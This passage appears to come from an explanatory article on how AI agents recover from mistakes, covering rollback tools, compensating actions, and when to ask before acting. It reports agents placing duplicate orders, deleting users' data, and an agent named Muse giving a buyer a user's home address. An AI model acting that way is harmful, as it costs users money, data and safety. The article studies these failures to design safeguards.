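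Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an earlier action, as when an agent places an order, hits an error on the next line and places the order again. The others deleted the user's data or took a new wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product. Refusing any action identical to an earlier one would have caught every harmful action in only 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. It would also have blocked actions that the task required in 30 episodes, since a user may want to make the same payment twice.

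An agent may also repeat an action when a service carries out its request but the confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (2026) tested this case and found severe duplication. The main tests used two small models, so stronger ones may do better.

Graphical agents seem to be worse at returning software to an earlier state. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested this and found that in one condition they succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Telling them explicitly how to recover helped the more general models, but even the best of them didn't recover fully.

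Letting ordinary software do the restoring is safer. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's conversation and working folder together at each of the model's decisions. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point, the software restores both, and the agent starts again with notes on what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, both models tested completed more tasks with this method than when they carried on, started over with notes, or had a second model review each action. This result shows that rewinding helps an agent finish its work, which isn't quite the same as restoring a user's files. AgentRewind restores only the files in the working folder and can't undo network requests or calls to other services.

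### Cancelling, correcting and what can't be undone

Users usually can't restore an online service to an earlier state, so they have to take a new action that compensates for the old one. Databases have long used a method called a saga, which pairs each step in a sequence with a compensating step. If the sequence fails, the software runs the compensating steps. *Always-On Agents* cites Chang and Geng, who applied the method to agents in 2025.

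Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then emails a friend the dates, all for the wrong week. The compensating steps are to send a correction, cancel the hotel and cancel the flight. The user may still have to pay a cancellation fee, and the friend may already have asked for the week off. If the hotel was non-refundable, like the stay that Muse booked for a Meta employee, cancelling it does not get the money back.

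When an agent discloses information, no later action can undo it. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, Matt Robb let Muse sell his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer Robb's home address, and the buyer appeared outside his house late at night. Robb had granted an "always allow" permission without realising that it covered this. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but the buyer still had his address.

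The same is true of what an agent has read. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that there was "no taking back" data an agent had already seen. The user may be able to ask the provider to delete it, but turning off a connection isn't enough. If she stops OpenAI's dots, a line of always-on agents, from sharing memory with ChatGPT, the information they have already received isn't automatically deleted.

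Whether an agent should ask before acting follows from what an undo would leave behind. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, R the harm that would remain after the best available repair, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Asking first is worthwhile if

p × R > c

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is wrong 1% of the time, and that interrupting the user costs her the equivalent of 10 cents. If putting a misplaced file back takes a dollar's worth of her time, the expected harm is one cent. That is less than the cost of interrupting her, so the agent should go ahead. For a non-refundable $300 booking, the expected harm is $3, so it should ask first. The cost of fixing a mistake also depends on whether she notices in time, since a deleted file can be recovered only while the backup exists.

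| Action | What remains after the best repair | Check beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving or editing files with staging or saved versions | Almost nothing | No, review afterwards |
| Deleting a file with no other copy | The loss of the file | Yes |
| Making a booking with free cancellation | A little time, if she notices before the deadline | Only for large sums |
| Making a non-refundable purchase | The whole price | Yes |
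| Sending a message or publishing something | Whatever people have read | Yes |
| Reading passwords or private messages | The provider's copy, and any later leak | Yes, or a rule set in advance |
| Deleting backups or the undo log | The loss of every later repair | Better to make it impossible |

A developer can make some actions safer. If the agent saves an email as a draft, or the mail program waits a few minutes before sending it, the user can still cancel it. GoEX also recommends that services offer a dry run, which shows what a request would do without doing it.

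Cursor tells Grok Bot's users to require approval for sending, purchasing, deleting and publishing. This is close to the formula, but it leaves out reading, which YoloFS does cover. When an agent tries to open a file that no rule covers, the file system pauses the program, shows the user which file it is, and denies access if she doesn't answer in time. She can turn her answer into a rule for that file or folder. This is harder to do for mail, because an assistant that asked before opening each message would be nearly useless. The user would have to decide beforehand which mailbox or folders it may read, and she couldn't reverse that decision for messages it had already opened.
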